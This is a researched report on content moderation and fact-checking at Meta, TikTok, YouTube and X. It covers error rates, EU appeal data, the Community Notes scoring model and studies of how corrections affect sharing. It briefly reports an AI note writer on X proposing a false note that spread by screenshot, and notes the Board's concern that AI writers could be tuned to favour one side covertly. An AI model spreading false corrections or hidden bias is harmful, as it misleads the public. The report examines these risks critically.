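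With fewer human reviewers, Facebook, as Meta was then called, acted on fewer posts in some areas. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), the company said it relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. Those reviewers also identified new images for the matching software to look for, so Facebook's automatic removals fell as well.

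The next table shows how many posts the company acted on in two areas. The later figures come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020), and the first-quarter figures for child nudity come from Gizmodo (2020).

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
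| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Instagram acted on half as much child nudity while reviewers were absent, and the amount recovered as they returned, as one would expect if their absence caused the fall. But action on child nudity rose on Facebook over the same months, so the absence did not affect both platforms in the same way. Hate speech removals more than doubled because the company expanded its automatic detection in English, Spanish, Arabic and other languages.

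The figures for suicide and self-injury look more dramatic but are weaker evidence. Facebook acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo. Most of that fall came before the reviewers had been away for more than a few weeks. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company later found that it had filed some self-harm posts under violent and graphic content, so the original 2020 figures were too low. On Instagram, action on self-harm rose from 277,400 posts in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third. The same misfiling affected the second-quarter figure, and the company had also widened its self-harm rules in the meantime.

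A drop in removals could also mean people posted less of the material. Prevalence data would help show whether they did, but the company didn't measure prevalence for nudity or violent content in the second quarter. It said it had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them.

Users also lost their main way to correct mistakes. Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter, and Facebook very few. In the first quarter, Instagram had restored 16,200 posts that it had removed as child nudity or exploitation after their owners appealed. In the second it restored 10, EFF found. Facebook also restored, without any user appeal, 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content. That was about 6% of its terrorism removals, up from about 3% in the first quarter.

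The software of 2020 was far less capable than an LLM, so YouTube's error rate then is a poor guide to the error rate of a platform that automates now. The episode is better evidence of what reviewers did. They stopped the software's false alarms from becoming removals, identified the images that software matched uploads against, and heard appeals. A platform that replaces its reviewers still needs people or software to do each of those jobs.

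### Meta's wrongful removals since 2024

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might be mistakes. This left out its actions against large spam attacks. The company then began to publish figures on its progress:

| Period | Meta's figure |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes in the US down by half since the previous quarter |
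| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes in the US down by more than 75%, measured weekly |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision worldwide above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About the same rate of mistakes, apart from a brief bug |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Precision worldwide about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

The first two figures give the number of mistakes in one country, and the precision figures give the share of removals worldwide that were correct. A platform can halve its number of mistakes without becoming more accurate. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts in a month, 150 of which its rules allow. If it removes 500 the next month at the same 85% precision, it wrongly removes 75 posts instead of 150, but it also leaves up 425 violating posts that it would have removed before.

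Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company cut its mistakes. Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many errors while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, gave some classifiers more signals, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It acted on fewer posts in a range of policy areas, and found a smaller share of them before users reported them. In January it had also loosened its rules and stopped searching for minor violations.

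Better signals would make a classifier more accurate, whereas switching a system off or raising its threshold mainly means acting on fewer posts. An extra layer of review may mean more human work. The EU figures for hate speech also suggest that Meta automated less in this period. According to the company's February 2025 report, software made 72% of hate-speech removals on Facebook. The share was 49% in the first half of 2025, based on counts in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

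The 2025 improvement in Meta's error rates cannot be credited to AI that replaced reviewers, because LLMs had only a small part in it. In early 2025 Meta was testing LLMs and using them to take posts out of the review queue when they were very likely to be harmless. In December 2025 Meta said it was still testing its more advanced models and planned to move to them "over the next few years".

Even after the improvement, Meta made 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta figures reported by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. That is about 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

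A quarterly average can hide a brief fault. In the fourth quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". If the usual rate matched the previous quarter's, the bug caused over half a million extra wrongful removals for each day it lasted.

The most recent figures are the first to cover a period when LLMs did much of the reviewing. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives Instagram's average precision as about 92% at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 8 in every 100 removals were wrong, down from up to 13. Facebook's precision went from "more than 90%" to "around 91%", which may be no change.

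The Instagram figure is the best sign so far that the newer AI reduces mistakes on a live platform, but Meta doesn't say what caused the rise. If LLMs had caused it, Facebook would probably have improved somewhat too. However, older software makes most of the removals, so even a much better reviewer would have a limited effect on the total. In Meta's internal tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people. An improvement of that size in half of the reviews might not show up in a rounded figure.

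Meta says its precision estimate covers most enforcement actions and that it is still working to include the rest, so some of the change in the error rate may come from changes in which actions Meta counts. The estimate also covers posts but not wrongly banned accounts, which are the subject of *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

### How much harmful material users saw

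A platform that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals and miss more violations. Meta reports that the prevalence of violating content has stayed "consistent" in most areas since it changed its approach to moderation in January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
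|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Second, 2025 | rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly better training and workflows for the people labelling the sample |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

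In late 2024 the figure was about the same as in the third quarter of 2020. By mid-2026 it had tripled, to about 20 views in every 10,000. Each explanation is plausible, but the trend is hard to interpret because some involve changes in what users saw and others involve changes in how Meta labelled it.

In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta acknowledges that its efforts to avoid wrongful removals had exposed users to more violent content. It had since taken steps to limit the increase, such as improving its enforcement guidance.

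Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* contrasted the increases in harassment and violent content with the fall in removals. Social Media Today argued that Meta's systems could have caught more of this material and that the company was presenting its choice to let it through as a success.

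The increases were small as a share of all views, but on a platform with billions of users they still amount to a lot of material. They also don't include posts that Meta's rules now allow.

Meta's own figures are steady, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. The group has long criticised Meta, and its definition of a hateful comment may differ from Meta's. An outside definition does have the advantage that it doesn't change when Meta's rules do. The finding and Meta's figures could both be right if Meta now permits most of the extra comments. In that case, the looser rules would be a more likely cause than the replacement of reviewers.

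### The fall in nudity on Facebook

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta says it achieved this "by deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps". The company does not credit LLMs with a fall in prevalence in any of its other reports since the start of 2025.

Meta was changing how it measured prevalence at about the same time. In March 2026 it said that it was using AI to help with the measurement and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report was the one that showed the fall in nudity. Its overview doesn't mention the new method, so it is unclear how much of the sample AI labelled, or whether AI was used to label nudity at all.

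Earlier changes in labelling have moved Meta's figures by at least as much as the fall on Facebook, which was about three hundredths of a percentage point. When the company retrained its labellers in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by three or four hundredths of a point. Better training also raised the measured prevalence of violent content in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In the second quarter of 2025, nudity appeared to increase on Instagram, although the company said users had not seen any more of it.

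Meta reported no similar fall in nudity on Instagram in 2026. Both platforms have the same rules, so if Facebook's figure fell only because AI labellers count fewer images as nudity than people do, Instagram's should have fallen too. That makes a real fall on Facebook more likely, unless Meta introduced the new method on one platform first. Violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which could be due to events in the world or to AI labellers counting more images as violent.

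Platforms may also underestimate how many violations users see if similar models both remove content and measure prevalence. Suppose users would otherwise see 100 images that break the nudity rule, and a model recognises and removes 60 of them. It leaves up the other 40 because it classifies them as harmless. If the same model then labels a sample of what users saw, it will make the same mistakes, and measured prevalence will be zero. Using a different model to measure prevalence would reduce the problem but might not remove it, since LLMs often make the same errors.

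Meta could check this by having people and AI label the same sample and publishing both results. If the human and AI labels both showed Facebook's nudity figure falling by about the same amount, Meta's claim for its LLMs would be fairly strong. Pinterest already tests its LLM labels against posts that specialists have judged, as Dobi and colleagues describe.

### What EU reports say about Meta's automated decisions

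Meta's report to the EU for the first half of 2025 gives another measure, the automation overturn rate, which is the share of automated actions that the company later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta calls it only a rough indicator, because some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes are never corrected.

For ordinary posts on Facebook, the reversal rate was higher than the overall 4.1% in all 24 official EU languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is probably lower because it also includes actions against accounts. Software closed about 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months, most of them under rules against fake and otherwise inauthentic accounts, and few of their owners would ask for them back. The rate for all automated actions can therefore be low even when a fifth of those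 on Spanish posts are reversed.

The table sets the overturn rate for ten languages beside the number of Meta's reviewers in February 2025, as compiled by INACH.

| Language | Automated actions on Facebook posts later reversed | Meta's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 427 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,110 |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 154 |
| German | 18.5% | 470 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 2,088 |
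| French | 15.7% | 630 |
| English | 10.7% | 212 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 4 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 6 |

Languages with few reviewers do not consistently have higher overturn rates. Maltese has one reviewer and the highest rate in the EU, but Estonian has six reviewers and one of the lowest rates. The software may work better in Estonian, or it may make just as many mistakes there but fewer people notice or correct them. A platform that cut its reviewers could see its overturn rate fall for the same reason, even if its software got no better.

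Meta relies on reversals to monitor its software. Before launching a new system, Meta has it record the decisions it would have made, without acting on them, and people check those decisions. After launch, Meta tracks the number of actions, appeals and successful appeals. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate. This monitoring works less well when users can't or don't appeal, as happened on Instagram in 2020.

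### Which appeals succeed

In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU appealed about 2.25 million removals of ordinary posts, and Meta restored about 786,000 of the posts, or 35%. The share restored varied greatly between policies. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in Meta's report.

| Policy | Removals made by software | Appeals that succeeded | Restored after appeal, as a share of all removals |
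|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult sexual solicitation and explicit language | 78% | 58% | 9.0% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46% | 6.8% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 68% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
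| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| All policies | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

Fewer than one in five appeals succeeded for hateful conduct, bullying, and violence and incitement, where people made at least half of the removals. About half of appeals succeeded for nudity, sexual solicitation and child exploitation, where software made more than three-quarters of the removals. This is consistent with the software making mistakes that a human reviewer would have caught, as happened at YouTube in 2020.

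The subject matter could also explain much of the difference. A second reviewer can easily see that a holiday photograph contains no nudity, but whether a remark is bullying is a matter of judgement, and the second reviewer may be inclined to agree with the first. It would be fairer to compare appeals against removals by software with appeals against removals by people, but Meta doesn't report them separately. Some of the appeals also concern posts Meta removed in an earlier period.

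Appeals probably correct only a minority of mistakes. Meta's precision figure for later in 2025 implies that up to one in ten Facebook removals worldwide was wrong. If the same was true in the EU, the 3.3% of removed posts that were restored after an appeal were about a third of those wrongly removed.

Meta also lets users appeal when they have reported a post and the company has left it up. It received about 1.94 million such appeals about ordinary Facebook posts and then removed about 190,000 of the posts, or 10%. These were false negatives even after a user had reported them. The count excludes violations that nobody reported and those that users reported but did not appeal.

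Account owners appealed 3.8 million closures, and Meta restored about 860,000 of those accounts, or 23%. The restored accounts were less than 1% of all the accounts it closed.

These results are fairly typical of the EU as a whole. Since the DSA began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. These bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

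The 52% is not an error rate for moderation, because only a tiny, determined minority of users take a dispute that far, and they probably have better cases than most. Some disputes also concern posts that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists potentially violating content among the disputes it accepted, alongside removed posts and suspended accounts. Still, the platforms had usually had a chance to correct these decisions, so their own appeal systems had failed to fix some clear mistakes.

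### TikTok, YouTube and X

TikTok reports much better results than Meta. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% on about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. If this meant that 99.2% of the removals were correct, about 220,000 would have been wrong.

TikTok's worldwide figures make that reading doubtful. In the last quarter of 2025 the company removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstatement rate should be lower than the true error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody corrected. Yet it is six times the error rate implied by TikTok's accuracy figure, though the two sets of figures cover different places and periods. TikTok's "accuracy" may count correct decisions to leave posts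 up, which would raise it well above precision.

By the second quarter of 2026, after the London job cuts, TikTok's reinstatements had fallen to 3.3% of its removals. This fits the company's claim that its reorganised moderation works better, but the rate could also have fallen because more users didn't appeal or because the appeals process became stricter. TikTok's EU removals are also hard to compare over time. They appeared to quadruple in the second half of 2025, to the 112 million reported in *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (Mobile Marketing Reads, 2026), but TikTok had started to count comments.

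The EU's public database of moderation decisions can't fill these gaps, because its entries don't record whether a decision was right. Trujillo and colleagues found that it is also missing most of YouTube's actions.

Their findings also suggest that X marks many automated decisions as manual. A researcher who compared X's "manual" decisions with another platform's automated ones would probably be comparing two automated systems.

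## What has taken the place of professional fact-checkers?

In the United States, volunteers now do the fact-checking on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that Meta used to pay journalists to do. On X, AI systems have begun to overtake volunteers in writing notes. By May 2026, eight automated accounts wrote half of the notes that appeared under posts, although people still voted on which ones to show. Outside the United States, Meta still pays fact-checkers, but in September 2026 it began testing their replacement in 16 Latin American countries.

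### How Meta's fact-checking works

Meta started its third-party fact-checking programme in 2016. By January 2025 it had about 80 partner organisations, 10 of them in the United States, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *How Meta’s fact-checking programme works*. Meta pays them for articles linked to particular posts. Each partner needs certification from the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, from a similar body.

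Suppose a Facebook user posts a photograph of an undamaged town, taken before a storm, and claims it was taken afterward. Meta's software might pick out the post because users report it as false or express disbelief in the comments. Fact-checkers can also choose posts themselves. Meta may show a suspicious post to fewer people while it waits for review, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. A fact-checker then looks for the original photograph or calls people in the town, and rates the post. The table's examples come from Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*.

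| Rating | Example | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | A real but old photograph offered as proof of a new event | Labels it and cuts its reach sharply |
| Altered | A speech with the word "not" edited out | Labels it and cuts its reach sharply |
| Partly false | A wrong figure for attendance at an event | Labels it and cuts its reach somewhat |
| Missing context | A clip of peaceful chanting that leaves out the same group's violence | Labels it but usually leaves its reach alone |
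| Satire or True | | Adds no label |

Meta also warns people who try to share the old photograph, and its software labels identical and nearly identical copies. It generally does not label posts that make the same claim in different words, because a small change of wording can turn a false claim into a true one. Accounts that keep sharing false or altered material temporarily lose reach and advertising income. Facebook said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that a rating of "false" cut an article's future views by over 80% on average.

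The programme has large gaps. Meta exempts politicians' speech and most opinion, and the Oversight Board has found that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue.

### The charge of bias

When Zuckerberg announced the end of the US programme in January 2025, he called fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said the programme had become "a tool to censor". More than 100 fact-checking organisations replied in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (2025).

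Fact-checkers had a good case against the accusation of censorship. They chose the ratings, but Meta decided the consequences and never let them remove a post or an account. Several fact-checkers had suggested less intrusive labels, which Meta did not adopt.

On bias, they pointed to the network's annual checks, which exclude organisations that have party ties or campaign for policies. Meta had praised these standards and had extended the programme to Threads only a year earlier. But an organisation with no party ties can still pick more claims from one side than the other. They also complained in the letter that Meta had shared little data on the programme's results, so outsiders had little evidence to test Meta's view or theirs.

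Politics probably influenced the timing. Zuckerberg made the announcement days before Donald Trump returned to office, and Trump said it was "probably" a response to his threats. In *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, Stray and Sneider (2025) agreed that the motive was political but argued that the programme had never gained trust or reached scale.

Meta shut its US fact-checking programme in spring 2025, after the first volunteer notes had appeared. Unpaid users took over from paid specialists, so the change was neither automation nor outsourcing to a cheaper contractor. In a separate policy change, Meta also stopped reducing the reach of posts found to be false.

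### From a proposed note to a published one

X launched its notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It renamed them Community Notes in November 2022, after Musk's takeover, and began displaying them directly under posts. Meta built its own version from X's open-source algorithm.

Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a contributor must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. For the old photograph, a contributor could write a note of up to 500 characters, which must link to a source, such as a page that carried the picture before the storm. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful or not helpful. A person's ratings count only after they have rated ten notes.

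Meta publishes the note if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. For two weeks, the note can disappear and return as more ratings come in. After that, its status is final. The person who wrote the post cannot delete the note but can ask for different contributors to review it.

A note does not reduce a post's reach, and the author gets no penalty. However, contributors can add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checkers could not rate.

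### The scoring model

To find agreement between people who usually disagree, the algorithm has to estimate their viewpoints. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics, and the software uses only their past ratings. It records "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, according to *Community Notes by X*. It then tries to predict each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

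The first term, μ, is a global average of how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for people who do so more readily. The note term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness. The last two numbers are viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The software adjusts all these numbers until its predictions come close to the real ratings. It also penalizes large values, but less heavily for the viewpoint factors than for the other terms. As a result, it attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high i_n only from support that viewpoint doesn't explain. X shows the note if i_n is above a threshold.

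In a hypothetical group of 100 raters, 90 have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 10 have a factor of −1. μ is 0.4, and every rater is equally generous, so i_u is 0. Everyone in the large camp likes note A, and everyone in the small camp rejects it. Note B has the support of 80% of each camp.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the large camp | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the small camp | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
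| "Helpful" ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint factor, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term, i_n | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one, which matches the ratings. The example ignores the penalty, which would make the numbers somewhat smaller. Note A would win a simple vote, but with a threshold of 0.3, X would publish only note B.

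The model measures agreement rather than truth, so Note A might be accurate but concern a subject on which the small camp won't accept correction. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In 74% of cases, users never saw the note.

A small group can also block a note on purpose. If the eight supporters of note B in the small camp changed their ratings to "not helpful", its viewpoint factor would rise to 0.4 and its note term would fall to 0, so the note would be blocked even though 72 of the 100 raters still supported it. Research that the Board cites found that 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. X restricts contributors whose ratings often differ from the final outcome, which makes this harder but may also penalise honest dissent. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community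 Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) observes that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint, and proposes a version designed to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better.

The viewpoint factor captures whatever division best explains the ratings, which need not be left versus right. An expert who advised the Board said it could be support for a particular football star. In a country with several religious or ethnic divisions, two large groups that usually disagree might both approve a note that is hostile to a third, and the algorithm would count their shared prejudice as consensus.

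### Fifty thousand notes and 49 million labels

By September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million US Community Notes contributors, who had produced over 50,000 notes. In the EU, where fact-checking continues, Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025, according to its filings under the EU's disinformation code, cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026).

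The two numbers measure different things. One fact-check can put a label on thousands of copies of a post, so 49 million labels do not mean 49 million checks. Mündges argues that copying explains most of the gap, because every copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. Meta says contributors can agree to add a note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, but this still requires more votes, while fact-check labels spread to copies automatically.

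A fairer measure is the share of false posts that received a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes covered 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. One site's choice of posts may not be typical, but the figure suggests that notes do not replace most of the old programme's work.

Notes also depend on the fact-checkers they replace. One study that the Oversight Board cites found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source in X's notes worldwide. If Meta's payments end and some of these organisations close, volunteers will have fewer sources to link to.

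### AI note writers on X

In July 2025 X announced that it would let outside developers connect AI systems that write notes, and the first appeared that September. X said that the bots "must earn the ability to write notes" and could lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. People still do all the rating, and an AI note has to pass the same scoring model as any other.

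*Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement from inside X. Automated checks test, among other things, whether a new AI writer's links work and whether its notes are abusive. Writers whose notes often succeed can submit more notes and get access to more posts. X limits the other writers because software can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them.

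*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers the first seven months. The table gives its main results. A note has a verdict if it received enough ratings from people with different viewpoints for the algorithm to accept or reject it.

| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share shown to users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
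| Share accepted, of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

Raters liked the AI notes, even on political subjects, where X showed 15.8% of them, compared with 5.7% of human notes. But the comparison somewhat favours the AI writers. They can write only about posts they consider misleading, while about 18% of human notes were on posts the writer considered not misleading, and those notes may be less likely to be shown. The acceptance rate also measures raters' approval, so it would not reveal an error that raters on both sides missed.

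About 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes got no verdict, based on the percentages in the table. The number of human notes stayed fairly steady over the seven months, so at that stage AI was adding to the volunteers' work rather than replacing it.

The share of visible notes written by AI then grew quickly. It was about 18% in early January 2026 and 23% in March, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

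Indicator described the people behind these accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that by October, X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the system. X therefore now writes many of the notes and runs the algorithm that scores them. Volunteers still have the final vote, and outsiders can inspect the notes and ratings because X publishes them.

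Voting can't stop every false note from spreading, because contributors can see and screenshot a proposed note before it has enough ratings. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a false note about the "No Kings" protests against Trump, and a screenshot spread the claim before raters had finished judging the note.

### Asking a chatbot

X users can also skip the notes and tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, in a reply to ask whether a post is true. Grok answers publicly in the conversation. In early 2026, Indicator's *Grok, is this true* suggested that the chatbot "could render the entire program redundant".

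Grok answers on request, without waiting for volunteers to find the post, write about it and agree. Nobody with a different viewpoint has to approve the answer first, which removes the one step that people still control on X. The answer appears as a reply in the conversation rather than a label on the post, so someone scrolling past may see the false claim but not the correction.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

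Unlike X, Meta does not use AI writers, and it told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to allow them. A contributor may still use AI to help draft a note and submit it under their own name. The Board warned that notes by AI writers could crowd out minority views, because many models learn from similar data. It also warned that someone could tune a model to favour one side while it appeared neutral.

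TikTok opened its own version, Footnotes, to US users in 2025 and kept its professional fact-checkers. YouTube began a small US trial of notes written by viewers in June 2024. Meta and TikTok copied X's feature but not its open data, according to Indicator's *Briefing*, so outsiders cannot repeat the R Street analysis for either company.

### The Oversight Board's opinion

In November 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it extended Community Notes beyond the United States. It did not ask whether notes were better than fact-checking, and it gave the Board only a few summary figures, in confidence. The Board therefore relied mostly on research about X, which may not apply to Meta's much larger platforms.

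The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, neither endorses nor opposes the expansion. It recommends that Meta initially leave out countries with:

- repressive governments and weak civil societies, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities
- a history of large disinformation networks
- a crisis or a long-running conflict
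- persistent obstacles to internet access

The Board also advises Meta to wait where it cannot support the local languages, to be careful before major elections, and to be extremely cautious where violent divisions do not fit on a single scale. The Board gives more weight to harm that notes might cause, such as a government identifying and arresting a contributor, than to harm they might fail to prevent, such as a rumour spreading before a correction arrives.

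The Board had "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation by themselves. It cited a study in which X published only 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. At the height of the 2024 UK riots, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times on X, and one of those posts received a note. Still, the Board approved of correcting posts without suppressing them, and thought notes could help in places with few or no fact-checkers.

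The Board asked Meta to report every six months on how it was weighing these factors. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it would implement the recommendation "in part". It promised to keep the Board informed and to consider the criteria, but did not commit to the six-month schedule or to leaving out any type of country.

Three months later Meta opened sign-ups in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, is not included, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). During the test, the public cannot see any notes, and fact-checking continues. Meta says it will publish notes and move away from fact-checking in these countries once it is confident the system works.

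The list includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, where the authorities have jailed critics. Contributors there are already joining through accounts that Meta can link to a phone number. The risk to their privacy therefore begins with the test, even though Meta can argue that the Board's advice concerned the launch and that the Board wanted tests beforehand.

Fact-checkers outside the United States have kept their contracts for 2026, though with less money, according to press reports that the Board cites. Mündges points out that Meta has not said how many notes would count as success, how quickly they would have to appear, or what result would persuade it to keep its fact-checkers.

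## Does misinformation spread further after the change?

No study has yet isolated how Meta's switch from US fact-checkers to volunteers affected the spread of misinformation. Fact-checks and community notes both make people share false posts less. But a note usually appears after a post has done most of its spreading, and most false posts never get one. On X, AI writers have helped nearly double the number of notes that users see, though volunteers still have to approve each one.

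### What a correction does once people see it

In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party and let them share these on their own pages. One randomly chosen group also saw a fact-check, and another could choose whether to read one. Both approaches reduced sharing by about 45%. Sharing also fell with each extra click it required, so a warning screen may work partly by interrupting people.

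Guriev, Henry and colleagues, in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, compared several measures on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. A general reminder about misinformation did better than fact-checks or an extra confirmation click. It reduced the sharing of false news and increased the sharing of true news.

It is harder to change what people believe than what they share. According to *Short term policies to fight disinformation*, studies consistently find that a fact-check cannot undo the effect on beliefs of first exposure to false news. A late correction may therefore stop readers from sharing a claim but leave them partly persuaded by it.

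Fact-checking had a smaller measured effect on Facebook than in the experiments. For 18 months from December 2021, a researcher worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP, one of Meta's partners. He collected data on 944 false stories that the team considered checking, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. AFP checked some and dropped others, for example because it lacked time or firm evidence. Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, compared how the two groups spread and estimated that fact-checking reduced circulation by about 8%. The whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "false".

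Facebook said in 2018 that a "false" rating cut a post's future views by over 80%. Both figures could be right. The 80% applies only to a post's views after it is rated, but a story also spreads before anyone rates it, and in versions that Meta's software does not match to the rated post.

Fact-checks also more than doubled deletions of posts in the checked stories, and Cage and colleagues found that the people who had posted them became less likely to share misinformation later. On X, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no such improvement. Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders may explain part of the difference. Meta's notes carry no penalties, so they may not reduce later sharing of misinformation either.

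### Most reposts happen before the note

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X showed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with the average of several posts that never got a note but had gathered views, likes, replies and reposts at a similar pace until the note appeared. The difference afterwards is the estimated effect of the note.

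| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures for the whole life are smaller because they include everything that happened before the note:

reduction over the whole life = reduction after the note × share of the spread still to come

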